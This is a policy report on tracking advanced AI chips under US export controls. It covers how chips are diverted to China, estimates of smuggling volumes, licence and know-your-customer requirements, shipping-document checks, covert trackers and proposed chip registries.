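# Tracking AI chips from export licence to data-centre use

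## How AI chips are sold, and how they go astray

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips relevant to this report, and other chips are usually compared with its H100. Most buyers buy servers with several chips inside and fill data centres with thousands of them.

Governments restrict these chips because advanced AI depends on them, and because chips, unlike software, have to be physically shipped. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, says US policymakers fear cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance. States also want to stay ahead of their rivals, as Kondi (2026) notes in *Covert Compute*, a study of how restricted chips reach China.

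In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for goods with both civil and military uses. BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the limits and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on. The rules have since been both loosened and tightened, most recently in November 2026, when exports to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries began to need a licence.

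The EAR also bind foreigners who resell the chips abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to checks that BIS could put in place within about a year, quotes the phrase "The law follows the goods." BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but arresting one requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Tracing the chips through a foreign company's books generally requires help from that company's government.

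### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and has them made in factories that are mostly in Asia. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE then build the chips into computers. Some end users (the organisations that hold and operate the chips) buy straight from Nvidia or a server maker, while others buy through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These rarely sell to end users directly. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world.

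Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that two features of this trade help smugglers. First, the chips are made outside the United States, where American police and customs officers have little chance to notice or stop a diversion. Second, the chips are sold multiple times between designer and user, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert them.

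Chips are easier to divert at some points in the supply chain than at others. Nvidia knows its server makers, and they know their distributors. These are large firms with auditors and a lot to lose. Chips become harder to track at the reseller, whose customers have no dealings with Nvidia. They can also be diverted after delivery, since an end user who received them legitimately can sell or move them. According to CNAS, smuggling typically begins with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald says that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country, sends them on to China and disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of chips or 10,000.

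The first sellers in the chain have limited legal reason to check who ends up with the chips. Nvidia and the server makers are legally responsible for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS reads "knowledge" broadly. A red flag in a transaction obliges the exporter to ask questions, and the exporter may not "self-blind", that is, deliberately avoid finding out. But a firm two sales away from the end user will see few red flags, and it earns nothing by searching for more.

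Chips can be hard to track even when the buyer is very large and well known. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The location of the other 50,000 is still disputed, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

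### Nvidia's two accounts

For a long time Nvidia disputed that its chips were being diverted. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in May 2025. He argued that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to keep track of, Quartz reported. But smugglers don't need to hide a heavy server if customs officers believe it is going to a lawful owner. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for BIS, told lawmakers that smuggling was a fact.

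On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang replied that he "regretfully" thought that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He called the supply chain "complicated and vast", with "sources of leakages" along the way (Decoding Fox News 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

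Huang's concession was limited. In his written evidence, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Given the knowledge standard, Nvidia's liability would depend on what it believed and when. Huang told the senators that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, months before he spoke in Taiwan, which makes his earlier denial harder to accept. An investigation proves nothing by itself, though, and he says he did not think Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire reports that Huang gave no clear answer when senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

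### Counting what nobody declares

Tavenner cites "one estimate" that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which she equates to the number in one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. She does not name the source, which is most likely Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. CNAS (2025) is the other candidate, but it covers only 2024, with a median of around 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS work to 2025 and arrived at 452,000, but that figure is in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in which a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI's total on the same measure is about 660,000, roughly a third of all China's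 AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached its figure from two directions. On the export side its researchers listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, drawing on indictments and press investigations. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then had to guess how much of this really reached China and how much other smuggling nobody had noticed. In outline:

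total smuggled ≈ amount alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

As a rough illustration, suppose that half of the alleged amount arrived. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000 H100-equivalents. If they detect 80 percent, it is 176,000, and if they detect 10 percent, it is 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws each unknown at random, puts the export-side total at about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple division therefore gives results close to the simulation's, and nearly all of the spread comes from the detection rate.

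That input also has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where comparable estimates are 25 and 33 percent. Chip smugglers may fare worse than drug smugglers, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the earlier shipments. Nobody knows whether the fraud figures apply to chips. Feldgoise compared the problem to an iceberg, where it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent is underwater.

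The list of allegations is also lopsided, with two cases making up nearly nine-tenths of its computing power. One is Megaspeed, and the other is the indictment of men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. Epoch AI discounts both, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The estimate would change substantially if either case collapsed in court or turned out to be much bigger than prosecutors now allege.

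The second direction starts from the market inside China, where dealers advertise these chips because selling them is legal. Epoch AI followed CNAS in multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each one handles. Both inputs are rough estimates. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bring in chips without a dealer, and arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

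The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they share some cases and rely on the same few newspapers. The combined interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million looks narrower than either method's own interval, partly because it averages the two sets of draws, as Epoch AI points out. Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum, but Epoch AI says they are neither a floor nor a ceiling, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived.

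Customs records offer a stronger check because they don't rely on prosecutors or reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons, and these figures cover only one route. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips. This is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands but doesn't narrow the estimate further.

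### What a check has to establish

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. This covers only detection, so someone still has to investigate the lead and bring a case.

Tracking a chip means establishing where it is, who holds it, and what it is used for. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a chip may be in the Malaysian data centre listed in its paperwork and still be held by the firm that bought it. If that firm rents the chip's computing power to a company in China, checks on location and ownership will find nothing wrong. Epoch AI's totals exclude such remote access because US rules generally permitted it at the time. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely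 accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

When a check happens matters as much as what it covers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller establishes a buyer's identity and ownership, happen before export and cannot follow the chip afterwards. Measuring a chip's distance by timing its replies over a network works only once the chip is plugged in, so this method cannot detect that a chip has vanished from a warehouse. It therefore helps to group the possible checkpoints, meaning moments when someone records or tests a chip's position, holder or activity, by four stages in the chip's life.

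| Stage | What happens | What a check there might catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | The seller vets the buyer, and BIS grants a licence where the rules require one | A buyer that is a front for someone else |
| Transfer | The chip passes between sellers, carriers and warehouses | A sale or shipment that departs from the approved one |
| Installation | The end user puts the chip into service in a data centre | A chip that never arrived, or has since left |
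| Use | The chip does work for its holder or for a customer elsewhere | A later move, or a user who could not lawfully have bought the chip |

How well each of these checks works depends on who is trying to evade it. Avellar and Grunewald consider three kinds of adversary. State-linked buyers have ample resources and want the chips, or the use of them, for themselves. Commercial buyers want the same thing for business reasons and hide behind shell companies or intermediaries. Brokers exist mainly to sell chips to forbidden destinations for profit. The two researchers rate a check "high" if it is hard for all three to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated actor could find a way round it, and "low" if one moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. These ratings are their own judgement, and nobody has tested the checks against real smugglers by these criteria.

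Brokers should be the easiest of the three to discourage. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and a broker has to cover all the costs of evasion out of that margin. A check that brokers can evade may still put them out of business if evading it costs enough, but a state-linked buyer that badly wants the chips may pay more.

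## Authorisation: licences and checks on the buyer

Before exporting an AI chip, a seller has to work out whether the sale needs a licence. This depends on the chip, the destination country, and who owns the company receiving it.

Classifying the chip is the easy part of authorisation. US rules grade chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, well inside the controlled range. Servers containing such chips need a licence wherever the chips would.

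Sellers need a licence for any destination in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) counts more than 20 of these, including China, Iran and North Korea. The requirement also covers Macau and two other groups of countries that worry BIS over national security or missile proliferation.

Most of the problems involve ownership. A seller needs a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country such as China, wherever the company itself is based, so a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese. BIS confirmed this reading on 31 May 2026. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an 18-month gap in enforcement before then may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences,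 although Trump administration officials disputed that any gap existed.

### Five more countries

The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS describes these countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House. The rule is an "interim final" one, so it took effect first, on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

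The requirement also covers sales inside each country, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singaporean reseller therefore needs a licence to supply another Singaporean firm. This matters because Nvidia loses track of its chips at the reseller stage. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period.

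Firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement as long as the seller files certain reports. An American cloud company can keep adding chips to its Malaysian data centres without licences, while a Malaysian competitor needs them. The exemption spares BIS many applications from large, familiar companies. But it depends on ownership, which a buyer can disguise, and it gives smugglers a new reason to set up or buy a company with an American parent.

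A licence requirement helps with tracking even if BIS approves nearly every application, because each application names the parties and the quantity, which someone can later compare with what arrived. If no licence is required, a seller can ship chips to Malaysia and leave BIS with little more than an export filing, or with nothing if the chips never pass through the United States. The same rule also requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed countries.

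### What an application contains

The most detailed public example of an application for AI chips concerns sales to China itself. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed these under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200 (a TPP below 21,000, with a separate limit on memory speed). To qualify, an applicant has to supply a set of certifications, the main ones being these:

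| What the applicant provides | Where the evidence comes from | Stage it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales figures showing that China and Macau get no more than half as much of the product as US customers | The exporter | Authorisation |
| Confirmation that no party to the deal is a military user or under certain sanctions | The exporter | Authorisation |
| A laboratory's confirmation of the chips' performance for every shipment | An independent US laboratory | Transfer |
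| A description of physical security at the site | The exporter, describing the buyer's arrangements | Installation |
| The buyer's procedures for keeping forbidden users off the chips | The buyer | Use |
| A list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | The buyer, or another party that knows | Use |
| An undertaking not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | The exporter, through the buyer if necessary | Use |

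Several of these conditions apply well after the sale. For instance, a buyer that rents out the chips takes on duties concerning its own customers for as long as the chips are running. A licence can therefore set conditions on every later stage, and BIS could add others, such as limits on cloud customers.

The strongest evidence concerns the chip's performance, which matters least for diversion. The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, do its testing there and own no stake in any party to the deal. It picks its own sample from each batch. These rules guard against a seller who ships a more powerful chip than the licence allows, but smugglers rarely need to misdescribe the chip. For the buyer's conduct, BIS relies largely on what the buyer tells the exporter. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods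 it thinks fit, but does not specify them.

BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Agencies produce such estimates as a formality, so this one is not a reliable measure of the real work, but 17 minutes would be little time to find out who rents computing power from a data centre in China.

The rule does help with tracking in one way, because it allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still applies to chips sent to China from a third country. Most of the factories are in Asia, so chips for approved Chinese buyers have to travel to the United States and out again, which gives American officials a chance to look at them that they would not otherwise have.

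### Approving a data centre in advance

An operator that expects many deliveries may prefer to be vetted once. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the Data Center Validated End User programme in 2024 for such operators. If an operator meets the programme's conditions, suppliers can send it any controlled goods that a data centre needs, except certain military items, without applying for a licence each time.

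In return, the operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which ordinary buyers don't have to do. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs, and that BIS's licence and export files show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, which may differ from how many it has now. The programme therefore provides a list of the chips that should be in a given building, which the rest of the authorisation stage lacks. The list depends on the operator's honesty, and if a chip leaves the day after one report, nearly six months can pass before the next report is due to show the loss.

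The programme may no longer exist in this form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised it in January 2025 through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Avellar and Grunewald, writing two months before the rescission, treated the inventory duties as current. Neither the summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions abolishing the programme. Most likely it survives in its 2024 version, because it predates the January 2025 changes that the rescission is aimed at. If so, more operators may want to join it, since suppliers to a Malaysian data centre now need licences they did not need before.

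### What a seller has to know

BIS sees only the information the seller gives it, so much depends on how thoroughly the seller must check the buyer. Under the EAR, a seller "knows" a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly probable, and BIS may infer this awareness from evidence that the seller deliberately avoided the facts. Avellar and Grunewald's example of such forbidden avoidance is a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

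BIS's guidance describes the red flags that oblige a seller to ask questions, such as a customer ordering far more chips than its business could use, or requesting a configuration that makes no sense for the address it gave.

A seller who notices nothing suspicious has traditionally been able to take the customer's word. That is reasonable for most goods, since few companies could investigate every buyer, but a smuggler's shell company may raise no suspicion if it has a tidy website, a bank account and a plausible order. The November rule is stricter. To comply with its new control on data centres, chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on each customer, which includes finding out whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls it. Exporters will probably learn how much investigation counts as robust only when BIS penalises someone for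 doing too little.

### Enhanced KYC, step by step

Exporters already do some know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They typically collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some compare these with a local business register. Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks for high-risk sales.

The exporter, or an accredited auditor (an inspector approved by BIS, a role that does not exist yet), would first collect documents on the customer's registration, its directors and senior executives, the sites where the chips will run and their intended use. The customer would also certify that it will not use the chips for military purposes or for weapons of mass destruction. The most important documents show beneficial ownership, meaning who ultimately owns or profits from the company, regardless of whose name is on the register.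 The exporter needs to know the parent companies, the shareholders and the percentage each one holds, at every level of ownership up to identifiable people or a government.

Next comes screening. The exporter checks the names against five US government lists:

- the Entity List, of foreign parties that BIS allows to receive certain goods only under licence
- the Treasury Department's sanctions lists
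- the Denied Persons List, of people and firms barred from taking part in US exports
- the Unverified List, of parties whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm
- the Military End-User List

Searching for a name takes seconds, but finding out which names to search for is slow, because a company on a restricted-party list will not order chips under its own name. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen and SolidIntel help by searching corporate filings for links between a customer and listed parties. They can only find links that are in their data, so a platform with old or incomplete records will clear a buyer whose owners have hidden their involvement well. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit the platforms too.

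Finally, the exporter completes a standard form attesting that it screened the customer against all the lists, verified the beneficial owners, and either found no red flags or resolved and documented them. It uploads the form and the supporting papers to an online platform, which BIS would have to build. The form commits a named company to specific statements, which makes it harder for that company to plead ignorance later if the customer turns out to be a front, but it adds no new information about the buyer.

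Avellar and Grunewald's proposal is circular. They suggest defining high-risk sales by the red flags in BIS's guidance, so the thorough check starts only after the ordinary one has found a red flag. But the buyers who most need a thorough check are those who passed the ordinary one. A trigger based on order size or destination would avoid this, though it would mean many more checks on innocent customers.

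### Checking the checkers

An exporter profits from the sale, so it has an incentive to do its KYC badly. Avellar and Grunewald propose having someone else review it. Whenever a customer bought more than a set number of restricted chips within 12 months, the exporter would have to file a report from an accredited auditor or screening platform. The report would give, in a fixed format, the customer's owners and affiliates, its sites, the screening results, any red flags and an overall risk rating. BIS's software would then compare the reports with licences and shipping records. A BIS officer would investigate if the shipping records showed a customer over the threshold with no report, or if a report listed the wrong facility.

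This comparison is the best part of the scheme because the shipping records would reveal whether an exporter had hidden the fact that a customer had crossed the threshold. The comparison would be less effective against a buyer who splits its orders. If the threshold were 500 chips a year, four shell companies could buy 400 each, or 1,600 in total, without triggering a report, unless someone noticed that they had the same owner.

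An audit also tests whether the exporter followed the procedure, but an exporter can follow it correctly and still be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald rate both enhanced KYC and the audits "medium", which seems fair for commercial buyers and brokers. The rating may be too high when a state is helping the buyer, because a state can issue genuine registration papers for a company that exists only to receive chips.

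They also rate "low" a check in which an auditor compares a customer's stated use for the chips with its line of business, using registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. If a biology laboratory ordered enough chips to train a large language model, the auditor would ask why. The check is cheap and needs no access to the customer's premises. But a determined buyer can set up or buy a company in the right line of business. A cloud provider makes the best cover, since renting out computing power is a plausible reason to want any number of chips. The check can also miss dangerous uses that need little computing power, because the order would not look unusually large. Avellar and Grunewald note that some weapons work may fall into this category.

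### Shell companies and an empty office

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing chips, had an ordinary-looking line of business and bought from Nvidia for about two years. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in The New York Times, traced its business listings to a near-empty office in Singapore, a shopping mall and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur, and a real Malaysian data centre. If Megaspeed had no American parent, the November rule would have required its suppliers to get licences for its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, giving BIS an occasion to ask who owned it.

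In the second case BIS did have that occasion. On 7 November 2026 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200 chips into servers (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher 2026, published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*). The reporters visited the company's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, and found a bare grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, which was 17 months old and had left few traces online. Many outlets repeated the story, often mentioning the vacant office.

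An empty registered office is a warning sign but proves little by itself. Companies often register one address and work at another, and a young firm might not have moved in yet. Megaspeed's office was also nearly empty, yet the company did have tens of thousands of chips.

New Matrix's ownership is more troubling. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a summary of the Times report in Taiwan's Newtalk, says that Chinese corporate records tied the company's owners to a private equity fund that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2024. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) identifies the fund as Wise Road Capital. Two analysts thought that New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund, but 彭 stresses that this is conjecture and that no government has confirmed it. The Times had raised questions in September about another approved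 company, Maginfra.

If the records are as described, a search of the Entity List for "New Matrix" would have found nothing, and the applicant could have certified in good faith that no listed party was involved. Tracing the owners would have revealed the fund. Enhanced KYC adds this step, which needed no secret intelligence, since journalists did it with corporate records.

The reviewers may have seen the connection and approved the sale anyway. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up such approvals. He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to an account of the same report by Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The pressure may have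 had nothing to do with New Matrix. But better screening software would help only if reviewers had missed the connection, not if they had known about it and approved the sale anyway. It may be relevant that BIS did not write the stricter November rule itself; its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

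Bad approvals did little practical damage at first. The United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Beijing had told Chinese technology firms to pause their orders and no chips had yet been delivered, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

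That may since have changed. Mills, crediting the Times, says about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. The figure is second-hand and surprisingly large. If all of them were licensed exports, the 50 percent cap would imply that US customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s. BIS can check that number because applicants have to report it. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the authorisation stage would already be over for these chips.

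### After the licence

The seller's information about a buyer at this stage is from a particular date. The exporter signs its attestation before the chips ship, and a sale of the company or the chips a month later does not make that attestation false. The exporter usually has no reason to check again unless the customer places another order, which a company set up for a single large purchase will not do.

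Parts of the law have the same limit. Under the November rule's control on data centres, the original seller's obligations depend on what it knows "at the time of the transaction", in Morrison Foerster's words. Whoever holds the chips later must apply for a licence if the use changes in a forbidden way, but a smuggler will not do so.

Screening remains worthwhile because refusing a buyer costs far less than finding its chips afterwards. It also forces brokers to spend money on less suspicious front companies, and each refusal delays them while the chips lose value. But after the chips have left, licence conditions provide information only if the buyer reports honestly or someone checks. The first opportunity to check is while the chips are in transit.

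## Transfer: documents, shipment tracking and the chip registry

Several companies record a shipment of AI chips on its way to a data centre, and the simplest way to track it is to collect those records and check whether they agree. Avellar and Grunewald call this an export documentation check. They propose tracing a random sample of chips from manufacturer to data centre, much as certifiers already trace sustainably produced commodities.

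### The paper trail

Suppose that an American server maker sells 125 servers, each holding eight chips, to a data centre in Malaysia. The freight travels with an air waybill if it goes by plane, or a bill of lading if it goes by sea. Both describe the contents and name the parties. The full set of records, in rough order, looks like this:

| Record | Who produces it | What to compare it with | Mismatch that may signal diversion |
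| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export licence | BIS | Purchase order and end-use statement | The order is for more chips than BIS approved, or for another user |
| Electronic export filing | The exporter or its freight forwarder | Licence | The filing names a recipient or country that the licence does not |
| Commercial invoice | The seller | Purchase order and export filing | The quantity differs, or the seller is billing a stranger to the deal |
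| Air waybill or bill of lading | The carrier | Invoice and export filing | The crates are going to a different company or port |
| Carrier tracking data | The carrier | Waybill | The crates split up, change route or stop somewhere unexplained |
| Warehouse receipt | The recipient's warehouse | Waybill and invoice | Fewer servers arrive than left |

The electronic filing is the easiest of these for officials to check. The exporter submits it through the government's Automated Export System before the goods leave, and the system returns an Internal Transaction Number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can look up the filing. The filings are confidential, so BIS would have to set up a way to share them with an outside auditor. Servers that go straight from an Asian factory to Malaysia have no such filing.

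A mismatch between two documents proves little by itself, since carriers reroute freight and clerks mistype quantities. Its value as evidence depends on who wrote the documents. A carrier has little to gain from lying about where it took a crate, but a buyer who is diverting servers will readily sign a warehouse receipt for all of them.

BIS already has the authority to review all these documents, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so. They propose that exporters upload the documents to BIS's proposed online platform, where language models could do much of the comparing. That might make it practical to check every direct sale instead of a sample. These checks would not stop a competent forger, who would make sure the numbers agree.

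### When the papers agree

Avellar and Grunewald rate documentation checks "low", because companies can forge documents or obscure who owns them. But smugglers may not need to forge anything. If the Malaysian buyer is a front that imports the servers legally before sending them on to China, every record in the table can be genuine.

In ordinary trade, a buyer who has paid for 125 servers and received 118 will complain, but people who receive diverted chips have no reason to report a problem. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that supply-chain tracing has traditionally helped buyers confirm that a chip is authentic and not stolen, but that recipients of diverted chips don't care about the chips' history.

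The records also become harder to collect as the chips move down the chain. An auditor could visit all three large distributors to find out which reseller bought which servers, but could hardly visit every reseller. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit the check to confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to forbidden customers. This keeps the cost down but leaves out the resellers, where chips are easiest to divert. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that the present arrangement is "kind of an honor-based system".

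### Trackers in the boxes

US agents can follow a shipment without relying on paperwork. In August 2025 Reuters reported that they had secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China. The report, carried in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), relies on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others in the server trade who were aware of it. In one case from 2024, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

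Customs officers were already using this method in 1985, when they intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport with a search warrant and put a tracking device in it. For the chip shipments, one source told Reuters that agents sometimes rely on administrative approval and sometimes get a warrant, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal trial. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* argues that agents need either a warrant or the company's consent. The two accounts may be compatible, because a seller who is not under suspicion can agree to the tracker. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers in its products, which does not rule out agents adding them afterwards.

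Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers based in China told Reuters they regularly search diverted servers for trackers. According to an affidavit filed that month in a US smuggling case, one alleged conspirator told another, "you must look for it carefully".

It is hard to say how well the tactic works, because Reuters could not find out how often agents use it and the trackers that people in the trade can describe are mostly ones that somebody found. A device that led agents to a warehouse in Shenzhen would probably stay secret until a trial. Even a tracker that smugglers find has some value, because smugglers have to open and search the servers before sending them on. But they can also leave the tracker in the approved warehouse, where it will keep transmitting the approved location.

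Trackers are most useful when investigators already suspect someone. Reuters describes their use only in selected shipments under investigation, and they cannot show where all exported chips are.

### The chip registry

A chip registry could provide that count. It is a central record linking each chip's serial number to its owner and declared location. The United States does not have one for AI chips, although researchers have proposed one for years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that chip producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer.

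Registration would start at the factory, which is practical because so few plants can make sufficiently advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023. Building a secret plant to make unregistered "ghost chips" would also be very hard.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version of the registry in which each entry holds the chip's serial number, ownership history, declared end use and any transfers between organisations or across borders. Customs officers would compare shipments with the registry and seize undeclared chips. A registry meant for tracking would also need the declared site, the chip's status (in transit, installed, under repair or scrapped) and the date when someone last confirmed the entry, because an address that nobody has confirmed for three years is weak evidence of where the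 chip is.

Once chips leave the factory, their owners have to keep the registry entries up to date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would require an update with the new owner and location at every sale, and describes such a registry as feasible in under a year. That is probably right for the database itself, but getting a small foreign reseller to fill it in honestly would be harder. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that re-exporters and governments everywhere would cooperate.

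If only the seller has to report a resale to the registry, a smuggler can invent a buyer. Requiring the buyer to confirm the sale makes this harder, but the smuggler can still use an accomplice or a shell company.

Repairs are a smaller problem if the faulty chip and its replacement each have an entry. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as faulty and sell them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. An operator claiming ten times that rate would attract attention.

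Scrapping is harder to verify, because a destroyed chip can't be inspected later. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) class verifying decommissioning as a "wicked" problem of chip security, meaning an open-ended one without a clear test of success. They class adding location features to a chip's firmware as a "tame" one. An owner could hide a chip's diversion to China by reporting it as scrapped. To prevent this, a registry could require owners to hand in old chips or destroy them in front of a witness.

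### Labels and keys

The registry also depends on identifying each chip reliably. Smugglers can move a serial number from one chip to another, or put a real chip's number on a replica. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is a stronger identifier. The chip uses the key to prove which chip it is, a process called attestation, which advanced AI chips already support.

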